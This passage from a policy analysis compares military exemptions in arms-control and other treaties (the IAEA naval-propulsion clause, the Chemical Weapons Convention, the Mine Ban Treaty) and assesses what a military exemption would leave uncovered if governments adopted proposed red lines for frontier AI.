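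2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. Under IAEA rules, that agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore negotiate how a state reports on its submarine fuel, but it cannot forbid the submarine or demand to see the reactor's design.

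This exemption is much stricter than the one in the EU AI Act, under which an exempt military developer reports to nobody. With a similar clause for AI, other governments would at least know that a military programme existed and roughly how large it was. But the last condition would be difficult to apply to AI, because a developer can copy a model and use it for military and civilian work at the same time, whereas a kilogram of uranium is either in the submarine or back in a civilian plant.

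For decades no state completed the procedure. Canada announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but cancelled them two years later. Australia, Brazil and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, now want such submarines. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) expects their programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards, some of it weapon-grade. By the IAEA's measure, 1,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium is enough for 40 bombs.

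The main test is Australia's programme to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United States and the United Kingdom under AUKUS, a pact announced in September 2021. The submarines' reactors run on weapon-grade uranium. Australia is to receive complete, welded reactor units with enough fuel for each submarine's lifetime, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Removing uranium from such a unit unnoticed would be difficult, so the risk in Australia's case is probably low. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse these promises.

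In June 2026 the three partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors that they were still negotiating an Article 14 arrangement. They said in *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, 2026) that the IAEA had already collected environmental samples in Australia and would be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that nobody had diverted declared material. That is the partners' own assessment of an unfinished arrangement. Under an agreement in force since January 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom may transfer nuclear material only once the arrangement is in place, as the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna told the Board that year.

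South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to start its own talks, and the two held their first technical consultation on 8 October. South Korea plans to make fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, well below weapon grade, and to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s. A foreign ministry official said Washington would not provide the material if the talks with the IAEA went badly, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The newspaper also reported that no country had yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement.

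South Korea's history shows why inspectors may want more than a state's own declarations. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA's Director General reported that the country had conducted undeclared enrichment and plutonium separation experiments. However, the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use.

Governments also disagree about who should approve these arrangements. In November 2026 China said that the Board and all IAEA member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such terms, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners had rejected similar Chinese objections two months earlier, arguing in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September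 2026* (2026) that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that states are entitled to negotiate safeguards in confidence. They promised that the finished arrangement would come to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board could reject it.

China is not a neutral critic, because it has its own nuclear-powered submarines and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, does not have to put their fuel under safeguards. But its concern about precedent is reasonable. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors, and it could ask for whatever terms Australia obtains. The AUKUS partners seem to accept part of this point, since they say they want to set the highest non-proliferation standard. Rauf reports that they first presented their approach as a standard for all states, then limited it to their own programme after China and others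 objected.

No state has yet used paragraph 14 to take nuclear material out of safeguards, so the harm from it is still only a risk. The clause was an easy concession in the early 1970s, when no state without nuclear weapons operated a nuclear submarine. It became a serious problem about fifty years later, when several governments wanted to use it. Negotiators who exempt military AI because current military models seem harmless could face the same problem much sooner.

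### "Exempt now, extend later"

Supporters of a civilian-only red line can hope that governments would extend it to armed forces once the treaty was working. The best precedent is in civil aviation. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. Eight months later the parties to the Chicago Convention adopted an amendment, Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment added a rule for armed forces to a treaty that otherwise did not cover them.

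The amendment took until 1998 to enter into force, but it has had some effect since. In 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that the convention created, found that Russia had broken this rule when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

Even so, the amendment left the exemption for military aircraft in place. It prohibits one act that air forces rarely want to commit and that many lawyers already considered illegal. It suggests that governments might later accept a ban on a particular military use of AI, especially after a disaster, but it offers little evidence about whether they would let a treaty restrict what their defence laboratories build.

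A national parliament can also extend a rule to its own armed forces. In 1987 the US Congress ordered the navy to follow MARPOL's rules on garbage, although the treaty exempted its ships. The navy needed new equipment to store and process waste at sea, and Congress later gave surface ships until the end of 1998, and submarines until 2008, to stop discharging plastic. Legislators could see the problem because plastic washes up on beaches, but they would find it harder to notice a dangerous AI model in a secret laboratory.

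Judges can narrow an exemption through interpretation. The Law of the Sea convention lets states exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory proceedings, and China has done so. When the Philippines brought the South China Sea case, the tribunal still ruled in 2016 on China's construction of artificial islands, because China had repeatedly described the work as civilian. China rejected the ruling. A government that publicly described an AI programme as civilian could lose a military exemption in the same way, if a court had jurisdiction and the government respected its decision.

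In the nuclear case, foreign suppliers have more influence than judges. Australia and South Korea depend on other countries for reactors or fuel, so those suppliers can require an arrangement with the IAEA before they deliver anything. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, notes that Brazil is also negotiating special procedures with the agency. But Brazil is developing its submarines largely by itself, so suppliers have less leverage over it. The United States and China train their own frontier AI models and would be even harder to pressure from outside.

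Despite these examples, the original exemptions have lasted. The text of paragraph 14 still gives states the same option as in 1972, and the exemptions for warships in MARPOL and the Law of the Sea convention remain in force. Governments exempted warships again in the 2023 treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. Lawyers tend to reuse wording that states have already accepted, so an exemption in the first AI treaty could easily become the model for later ones.

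Gilligan's example of the eleven states suggests another reason. An exemption helps bring reluctant powers into a treaty, but as members they also help decide whether to extend its scope. They can block the change if they have enough votes or the treaty requires consensus, and if they lose, they can usually decline to ratify the amendment. Drafters could reduce this problem by giving the exemption an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it, but none of the exemptions in the table has one.

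These precedents are also a biased sample. Negotiators tend to exempt armed forces where military activity matters less to the treaty's purpose, as with airline safety or oil from tankers. Where the weapon itself was the problem, as with chemical weapons and landmines, they wrote treaties that bind armies. We also cannot know how many states would have joined the Chicago Convention or MARPOL without the exemptions. The long membership lists therefore do not show that an exemption would work as well for AI. Nuclear safeguards come closest to a fair test, because the exempt submarines can run on the same material a state would need for a bomb. That exemption caused little trouble while nobody used it, but the first three states to try have already divided the IAEA's Board.

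## How did treaties that bind armed forces win members?

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which binds armed forces without exemption. It has 193 parties, the same number as the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which leaves out military aircraft, so a treaty can win wide membership without exempting the military. Other treaties that bind armed forces have been less successful. The largest military powers stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, and the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has never entered into force.

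### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may never develop, possess or use chemical weapons, but their industries need many toxic chemicals. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, and the German army released it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915. Article II therefore defines a chemical weapon by its owner's purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The convention permits:

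- industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control at home

The second item lets armies keep their defensive work. A defence laboratory can make nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. But a state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total, and must make most of it at one small facility that international inspectors visit. It must also report on its protective programme every year. One tonne is plenty for testing equipment but far too little for a war. When the convention entered into force in 1997, Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000.

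The permission for law enforcement has caused more trouble. Police may use tear gas, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement. It took the parties until 2021 to decide, by a divided vote, that police may not spray chemicals of this kind.

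Doubts about the military usefulness of chemical weapons made the ban easier to accept. Gas drifts with the wind, and soldiers with masks and suits can survive it, although the equipment slows them down. In 1985, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock. In 1991, an American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any itself. Less than three months later, President George H. W. Bush dropped his demand to keep 2 percent of the American stock and gave up the right to retaliate with gas once the convention was in force. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 1994 that the country did not need chemical weapons to deter others from using them.

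That reasoning suited a rich army with good protective equipment and nuclear weapons. Iraq had used gas to great effect in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, many of whom had no protection. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the convention, and Israel has not ratified it. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and later used sarin and chlorine in attacks.

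The chemical industry helped too. Companies took part in trial inspections and advised negotiators on how inspectors could work without exposing trade secrets. They also stood to lose sales, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with states outside it. American manufacturers warned the Senate that staying out of the convention could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

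### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also bans a weapon while allowing defensive work. Its parties may keep germs and toxins if their types and quantities have a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. An army may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* therefore calls the ban "not absolute". But the convention sets no limit on quantities like the chemical treaty's one tonne, and it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

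The United States renounced germ weapons before negotiators finished the treaty. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, after a review in which advisers questioned whether the country needed the weapons. Germs take days to disable an enemy and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. American trials in the Pacific had suggested that germ weapons could cover large areas, so the doubts were mainly about control and need.

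The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and served as one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose drug and vaccine work provided cover for a much larger weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in that programme on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

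In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A weapons programme can easily pass as permitted defensive work when outsiders cannot inspect it, because both may use the same equipment and germs. The Soviet case also shows that two governments can accept the same ban while valuing the weapon very differently. The case does not prove that inspections would have exposed the Soviet programme. In the 1990s Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites, but it never opened the military ones.

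Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters and would expose both biodefence work and company secrets. American drug companies had also opposed routine inspections. A few weeks later, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Officials called these projects defensive, which may well be true, but the convention gave no outsider the authority to check.

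### Blinding lasers

States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum where talks on autonomous weapons later stalled. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites it as a successful ban adopted before the weapon was widely used.

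The technology for blinding lasers already existed. A Chinese state company was advertising a laser that could injure eyes at a distance of kilometres, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to find and disable enemy optical equipment. But no army had organised its forces around such weapons, so armies lost little by giving them up. The Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people about a month before the protocol was adopted, and soon cancelled the rifle-mounted system.

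Armies wanted to keep their other lasers, and the protocol on blinding laser weapons lets them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors, provided they take feasible precautions against blinding people. It does not cover incidental blindness from these uses, and it does not expressly forbid states to develop or produce the banned weapon. All five permanent members of the Security Council eventually joined, the United States only in 2009.

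The protocol is a good precedent for acting early but a weak one for restricting research. Its application also depends on what a weapon was designed to do, which an outsider may struggle to establish. A manufacturer could say that a laser that damages eyes was designed for use against cameras and gunsights.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

Together with a coalition of civil society groups, Canada, Norway and other middle-sized states led the campaign for the Mine Ban Treaty outside the consensus forum. The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines set off by a person's presence or contact. It leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful and lets armies keep a small number of the banned mines for training in detection and clearance.

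Military opinion was divided. In 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in 1991, publicly urged President Bill Clinton to support a ban on landmines. Clinton had championed a ban early on, but the United States never joined the treaty, primarily because the Department of Defense argued that it needed mines to defend South Korea, according to CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024). Unlike in most of the talks on autonomous weapons, the public record shows a defence ministry's objection.

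The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). France and the United Kingdom are members. The 35 states outside include the United States, Russia, China and India, as Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reported. Many of them have hostile neighbours or long borders to guard. *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), from the Meeting of the States Parties, quotes their explanations. Israel calls mines "an essential defensive tool" against infiltration, and India says that effective and affordable alternatives would make mines easier to eliminate.

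#### Did the ban affect states that stayed out?

Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the Mine Ban Treaty created a social standard that changed the behaviour of non-members too, including the United States. The American record long supported him. Abramson notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the United States produced no new mines, used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

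But countries outside a treaty do not always show restraint because of it. Israel stopped exporting mines in 1994 and South Korea in 1995, before states had adopted the ban. Members' compliance may not always be an effect of the treaty either. Peace Science Digest, summarising a 2018 study by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, points out that governments that had not used mines before may have been both more likely to join and more likely to comply. The treaty would then have changed behaviour less than the record suggests. It still required members to give up weapons, and Human Rights Watch reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

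American restraint has also been easy to reverse. Abramson reported that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits and ordered a policy that would let commanders use some of the banned mines anywhere in the world. The campaigners' monitoring report for 2026 lists the United States as a "possible" recent user, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

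#### The withdrawals

The first states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty were Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five had joined when a Russian invasion seemed much less likely, though Finland and Poland had waited until 2012.

Defence ministers publicly led the move to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025, the ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025).

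Finland made the most specific military case for leaving the mine ban treaty. Its armed forces concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be easy for conscripts to use, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. The National reported that Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028 and that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million.

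Poland objected mainly to the lack of reciprocity. In 2025 it told the treaty's members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". In its formal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), the government wrote that remaining a member would put it at a "grave disadvantage" because an enemy could exploit its restraint. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

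The withdrawals followed the treaty's rules, which require six months' notice. A state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine could not leave for that reason, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The wartime rule has kept Ukraine legally bound, but Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including some that it drops from drones.

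Governments facing insecurity sometimes still join the ban. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Its defence ministry had said in 2019 that it had no objection, and its army had already given up mines by then. Lebanon's army therefore had much less to give up by joining than Finland's had by staying in.

### The nuclear test ban treaty

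The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, whether military or civilian. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes ratify it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The United States led the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and signed it first, but the president's leadership was not enough to win over the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that the country could maintain its arsenal indefinitely without tests, or that monitors could detect very small ones. Still, only North Korea announced any nuclear tests between 1999 and 2025, so the treaty may have reinforced a restraint that governments had other reasons to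 keep, even though it has not entered into force.

### Membership compared

The table sets these treaties beside three that exempt armed forces.

| Treaty | Military exemption | Parties | Permanent members inside | Activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | 193 | All five | Possession and use of the weapon |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Nearly 190 | All five | Development and possession of the weapon |
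| Blinding lasers protocol | No | About 110 | All five | Use and transfer of one type of laser |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No | 162 | France, United Kingdom | Production, possession, transfer and use |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | No | Nearly 180, not in force | France, United Kingdom | All nuclear explosions |
| Chicago Convention | Yes | 193 | All five | Civil aviation |
| MARPOL | Yes | About 160 | All five | Pollution from non-state ships |
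| Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards | Yes | About 190 | All five | Nuclear material in peaceful use |

The long membership lists of treaties that bind armed forces warrant the same caution as those of treaties with exemptions, because governments were most willing to ban weapons whose value their armed forces already doubted.

### Conditions for military acceptance

The clearest pattern is that states accepted bans on weapons of low or doubtful military value. The United States decided it could do without germ weapons, gas and blinding lasers before it accepted a ban on each. Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty judged that they could manage without mines, while states that expected a land invasion often disagreed. A weapon's value can also rise after a state joins a ban, as the value of mines did for Finland and Poland.

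Each of the four weapons treaties also permits some work, such as testing gas masks or training mine clearers. These exceptions make a ban easier for a defence ministry to accept, because it can give up a weapon without losing its protection against an enemy that keeps one.

Industry's willingness to accept inspection mattered only for the chemical weapons treaty. Chemical companies would have lost trade if their government had stayed out of the treaty, whereas drug companies saw inspections mainly as a threat to their secrets. The laser and mine treaties created no routine inspections of industry, so they provide no evidence on whether its willingness matters.

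The effect of leadership by a great power is harder to judge, because that leadership may itself result from a weapon's low military value. Nixon and Bush could champion bans on weapons that American forces no longer thought they needed. The campaign to ban mines succeeded without such a leader, but most of the great powers did not join the treaty. With so few treaties to compare, these conditions are better seen as helpful than as necessary.

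### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Governments expect frontier AI to be very useful to their armed forces, so a general limit on military AI would fail the test of restricting only what has little military value. Particular red lines might still pass it.

The best candidate for a red line that binds armed forces is probably a ban on AI systems that people cannot switch off. Commanders have little use for a weapon that nobody can recall, and this lack of control also counted against biological weapons. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission has some of the same appeal, but governments have already released computer code that spreads by itself. In 2017 Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya, a program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and hit Russian companies too. A cyber command might accept that risk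 again for a large enough advantage.

Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons also seems to offer little, since leaders want to make that decision themselves. It offers more to a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation in that case. According to later accounts by people involved, its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system they built left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A state with a small or vulnerable arsenal might decide differently.

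A party to the Biological Weapons Convention has no lawful offensive use for a model that gives expert help with biological weapons. But its defence scientists may want that capability to predict new threats and design vaccines, so a red line would need to permit some protective work. Permitting such work without verification is risky, since the Soviet Union secretly ran an offensive programme after joining the convention, which has no verification system.

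The chemical treaty's limit on quantity would not solve that problem. A tonne of nerve agent is too little to fight a war, but one copy of a dangerous model contains the whole capability, and its owner can make more copies at almost no cost. Negotiators could instead borrow the treaty's idea of a single declared facility and require the model to be kept there.

Cyber-offensive agents, autonomous weapons and systems that improve themselves are likely to have high military value. If a government believed that self-improving AI would give its rival a lasting lead, it would object to one-sided restraint as Poland did with the mine ban, and probably more strongly.

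Industry's position is mixed. Some senior staff signed the Global Call and some companies signed the Paris declaration, but neither text gave inspectors access to laboratories. AI companies have valuable secrets to protect, as drug companies do, and many sell to armed forces. A treaty could give them a reason to accept inspection if it restricted trade in advanced chips or AI services with states outside it, as the chemical treaty did with chemicals. That incentive would be weaker in the United States and China, which have large home markets and build most of the leading models. Neither government signed September's call for mandatory testing, so binding red lines still lacked great-power leadership.

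An early ban could help where armed forces do not yet depend on a capability, as with blinding lasers. It would also need stricter withdrawal rules than the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland needs years to rebuild its stock of mines after leaving that treaty, which gives other states some warning. A state that gave six months' notice to leave an AI treaty and had kept a copy of a forbidden model could start using it the day its withdrawal took effect.

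## What would a military exemption leave uncovered?

Suppose governments adopted every red line on the Global Call's list but exempted armed forces, security services and their contractors, much as the EU AI Act does. How much each red line still prevented would depend on who can do what it prohibits and whether older law already bars armed forces from doing it. That older law mostly covers how states treat people and which weapons they hold, and contains almost nothing about which AI models they may train.

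### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Only governments have nuclear weapons, so a ban on letting AI launch them would bind nobody if armed forces and their contractors were exempt. International humanitarian law would still apply to the attack. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to that law, though it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme cases of self-defence. But no treaty requires a human to make the decision to launch. The Future Society reports that participants in the Athens Roundtable also worried about AI that only advises leaders, because fast machine analysis could leave them too little time to think. A launch ban might not address that danger even without an exemption.

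A military exemption would leave slightly more of a ban on autonomous weapons in place. The ban would still cover armed groups, private security companies and perhaps the police, but not the armies that develop and use most of these weapons. Those armies would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants, and many would have to review new weapons for legality, but neither duty requires a person to choose the target.

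An attack in July 2026 shows what the red line would add. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, a Help Net Security opinion article relaying New York Times reporting, describes a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the area, but its software reportedly chose the target. If the operators aimed at civilians or neglected precautions, they broke humanitarian law, as they would have with a piloted drone. The law does not treat the software's choice of target as a separate violation.

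A limit on training large models would not fill this gap. The drone in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small chip designed for civilian products. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's forces use the same kind of chip to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. No plausible limit on frontier training would cover models that small, even one with no military exemption, so only a rule about the weapons themselves would cover them.

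### Cyber attacks and mass surveillance

The Global Call's red line on cyber attacks concerns the uncontrolled release of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that can disrupt critical infrastructure. With an exemption, companies would still have to prevent their public models from acting as such agents, which would hinder criminals. But the red line would not apply to the cyber commands and intelligence agencies that carry out many of the most sophisticated attacks.

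Those bodies are interested in the same models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two US congressional committees found a Chinese military procurement notice specifying a model from the company DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

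The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, and most governments accept that a cyber attack can count as force if it does as much damage as a bomb. Humanitarian law also protects civilian networks during an armed conflict. But most state hacking happens in peacetime and does too little damage to count as force. International law has no general ban on espionage and no specific rule against releasing self-spreading code. Western governments responded to NotPetya, the Russian program that spread worldwide in 2017, with sanctions and criminal charges.

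For mass surveillance, the breadth of the exemption matters most. If it covered only armed forces, a red line would still bind the police and most domestic agencies. If it also covered national security, it would exempt the agencies with the most advanced surveillance systems, and governments could classify some police work as national security too.

Human rights law would still apply, but unevenly. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that its duties under the covenant do not extend to people outside its territory. People in Europe can rely on the stricter tests of the European Convention on Human Rights. In all these cases, the law restricts surveillance itself, but a government may generally build and test a surveillance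 system beforehand.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Existing law covers armed forces best on chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help other states make or acquire biological weapons, and Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, forbids support for terrorists who seek such weapons. An army that used an AI model to design a biological weapon would break the law even if an AI treaty exempted military uses. The Future Society reports that several participants in the Athens Roundtable preferred to have courts apply these conventions to AI because new negotiations might produce weaker rules.

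The conventions define weapons as chemicals, germs, toxins, and the equipment to deliver them. This leaves out a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training that determine what the model can do. A defence laboratory could therefore train a model that designs dangerous pathogens, say that it wanted to develop vaccines, and break no rule. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition, which no treaty contains, that would count a system able to design new pathogens as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended.

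Even so, a civilian-only rule would probably keep most of its value against biological weapons. The main worry about models that help with these weapons is that many people could use them, including a few who want to kill. A military model with several hundred vetted users adds much less to that danger, as long as nobody steals it or uses it in a secret weapons programme.

### Large-scale manipulation

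With a military exemption, a ban on manipulating populations would still cover companies, political consultants and their AI suppliers, but not military propaganda, which armed forces already want to improve with AI. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises research on Chinese military tenders, including some for deepfake technology. The researchers also found plans for systems that identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. The US military has also run propaganda abroad. In 2020 and 2021, it used fake social media accounts to discourage people in the Philippines from taking a Chinese Covid vaccine.

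Humanitarian law allows armies to deceive an enemy, but they may not, for example, pretend to surrender in order to attack. In peacetime, states may not coerce one another in their internal affairs, but it is hard to show that persuasion amounts to coercion, even when it relies on false messages from fake accounts. Armed forces would therefore keep wide freedom to run influence campaigns abroad.

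### Loss of control

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approved and took part (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*). Participants in London discussed more specific bans, including one on systems that update their own weights in real time and another on giving advanced models direct access to the computers that host them, according to The Future Society.

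A military exemption would leave all the red lines in force for civilian companies. For armed forces, other law offers very little to replace them. Humanitarian law focuses on attacks and the means of carrying them out, and a weapons review need not cover a general-purpose model. Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. That duty presumably applies to a military laboratory, but it does not specify what care a developer of self-copying AI should take, and it gives nobody a right to inspect. It would mainly be useful for claiming compensation after an accident.

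Under a military exemption, some of the world's AI training could proceed without any specific international rule on loss of control. Whether that defeats the purpose of the red line depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

### When one exempt developer matters

Economists have studied the same question for public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions from those whose supply is set by the smallest contribution. He called the latter rule "weakest-link". Imagine an island where each landowner maintains part of the sea wall: the water comes in over the lowest part, however high the rest may be. (Hirshleifer also described "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts.)

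Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applied these categories to states. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world can eradicate polio only if every country does, whereas it can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro.

Suppose ten developers train frontier AI. A treaty limits the computing power each may use for a training run but exempts one developer, which works for a defence ministry. All the numbers that follow are invented.

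The harm from fraud adds up across developers. If there are ten developers, and each one's models enable 100 units of fraud a year without the treaty's limit and 10 units with it, the total is 1,000 units with no treaty and 100 if everyone complies. With one developer exempt, the total is 9 × 10 + 100 = 190 units, so the treaty still prevents 810 of the 900 units it could have prevented, or 90 percent.

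Loss of control may work differently, because one uncontrolled system could harm everybody. If *n* developers exceed the limit, each with the same independent chance *p* of losing control over the next decade, and developers within the limit have no chance of doing so, the chance that at least one developer loses control is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance for each developer above the limit | Total risk with no treaty | Total risk with one developer exempt | Share of risk removed |
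|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

If an accident is unlikely for any single developer, the total risk is close to the sum of each developer's risk, so the exemption does little more harm than it does for fraud. If exceeding the limit usually causes an accident, the exempt developer alone largely determines the outcome. Loss of control is therefore a weakest-link problem only to the extent that training above the limit is very dangerous. The more dangerous someone thinks such training is, the more reason they have to want a red line and the less reason they have to accept an exemption.

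The table assumes only one exempt developer, which is favorable to the exemption. If the United States, China and Russia each had one, and each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of an accident, the remaining risk of at least one accident would be 27 percent instead of 10. The exempt developers might also train larger models than anyone else did before the treaty.

Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, because a landowner on the island who neglects the wall gets flooded too. A defence ministry would also suffer if it lost control of an AI system, so it has a motive for care even without a treaty. But that motive works only if the ministry recognises the danger and fears it more than falling behind a rival. If the ministry is careless, everyone else's restraint achieves less, which makes it harder for other developers to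 justify complying.

An exemption could also undermine the treaty's withdrawal rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyses a limit of this kind and recommends letting states leave on four months' notice. Finke reasons that a member might need to respond to an outsider that had obtained enough chips and was starting to build a data centre, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A rival with an exempt military data centre would already have the facility it needed, so four months' notice could be too long.

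### Military use of commercial models

The illustration treats the exempt developer as separate from the other nine. In practice, armed forces buy much of their AI from companies that also serve the public.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with frontier AI companies (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gives details from more than 400 pages of documents released after a freedom of information lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million. The work covered logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks.

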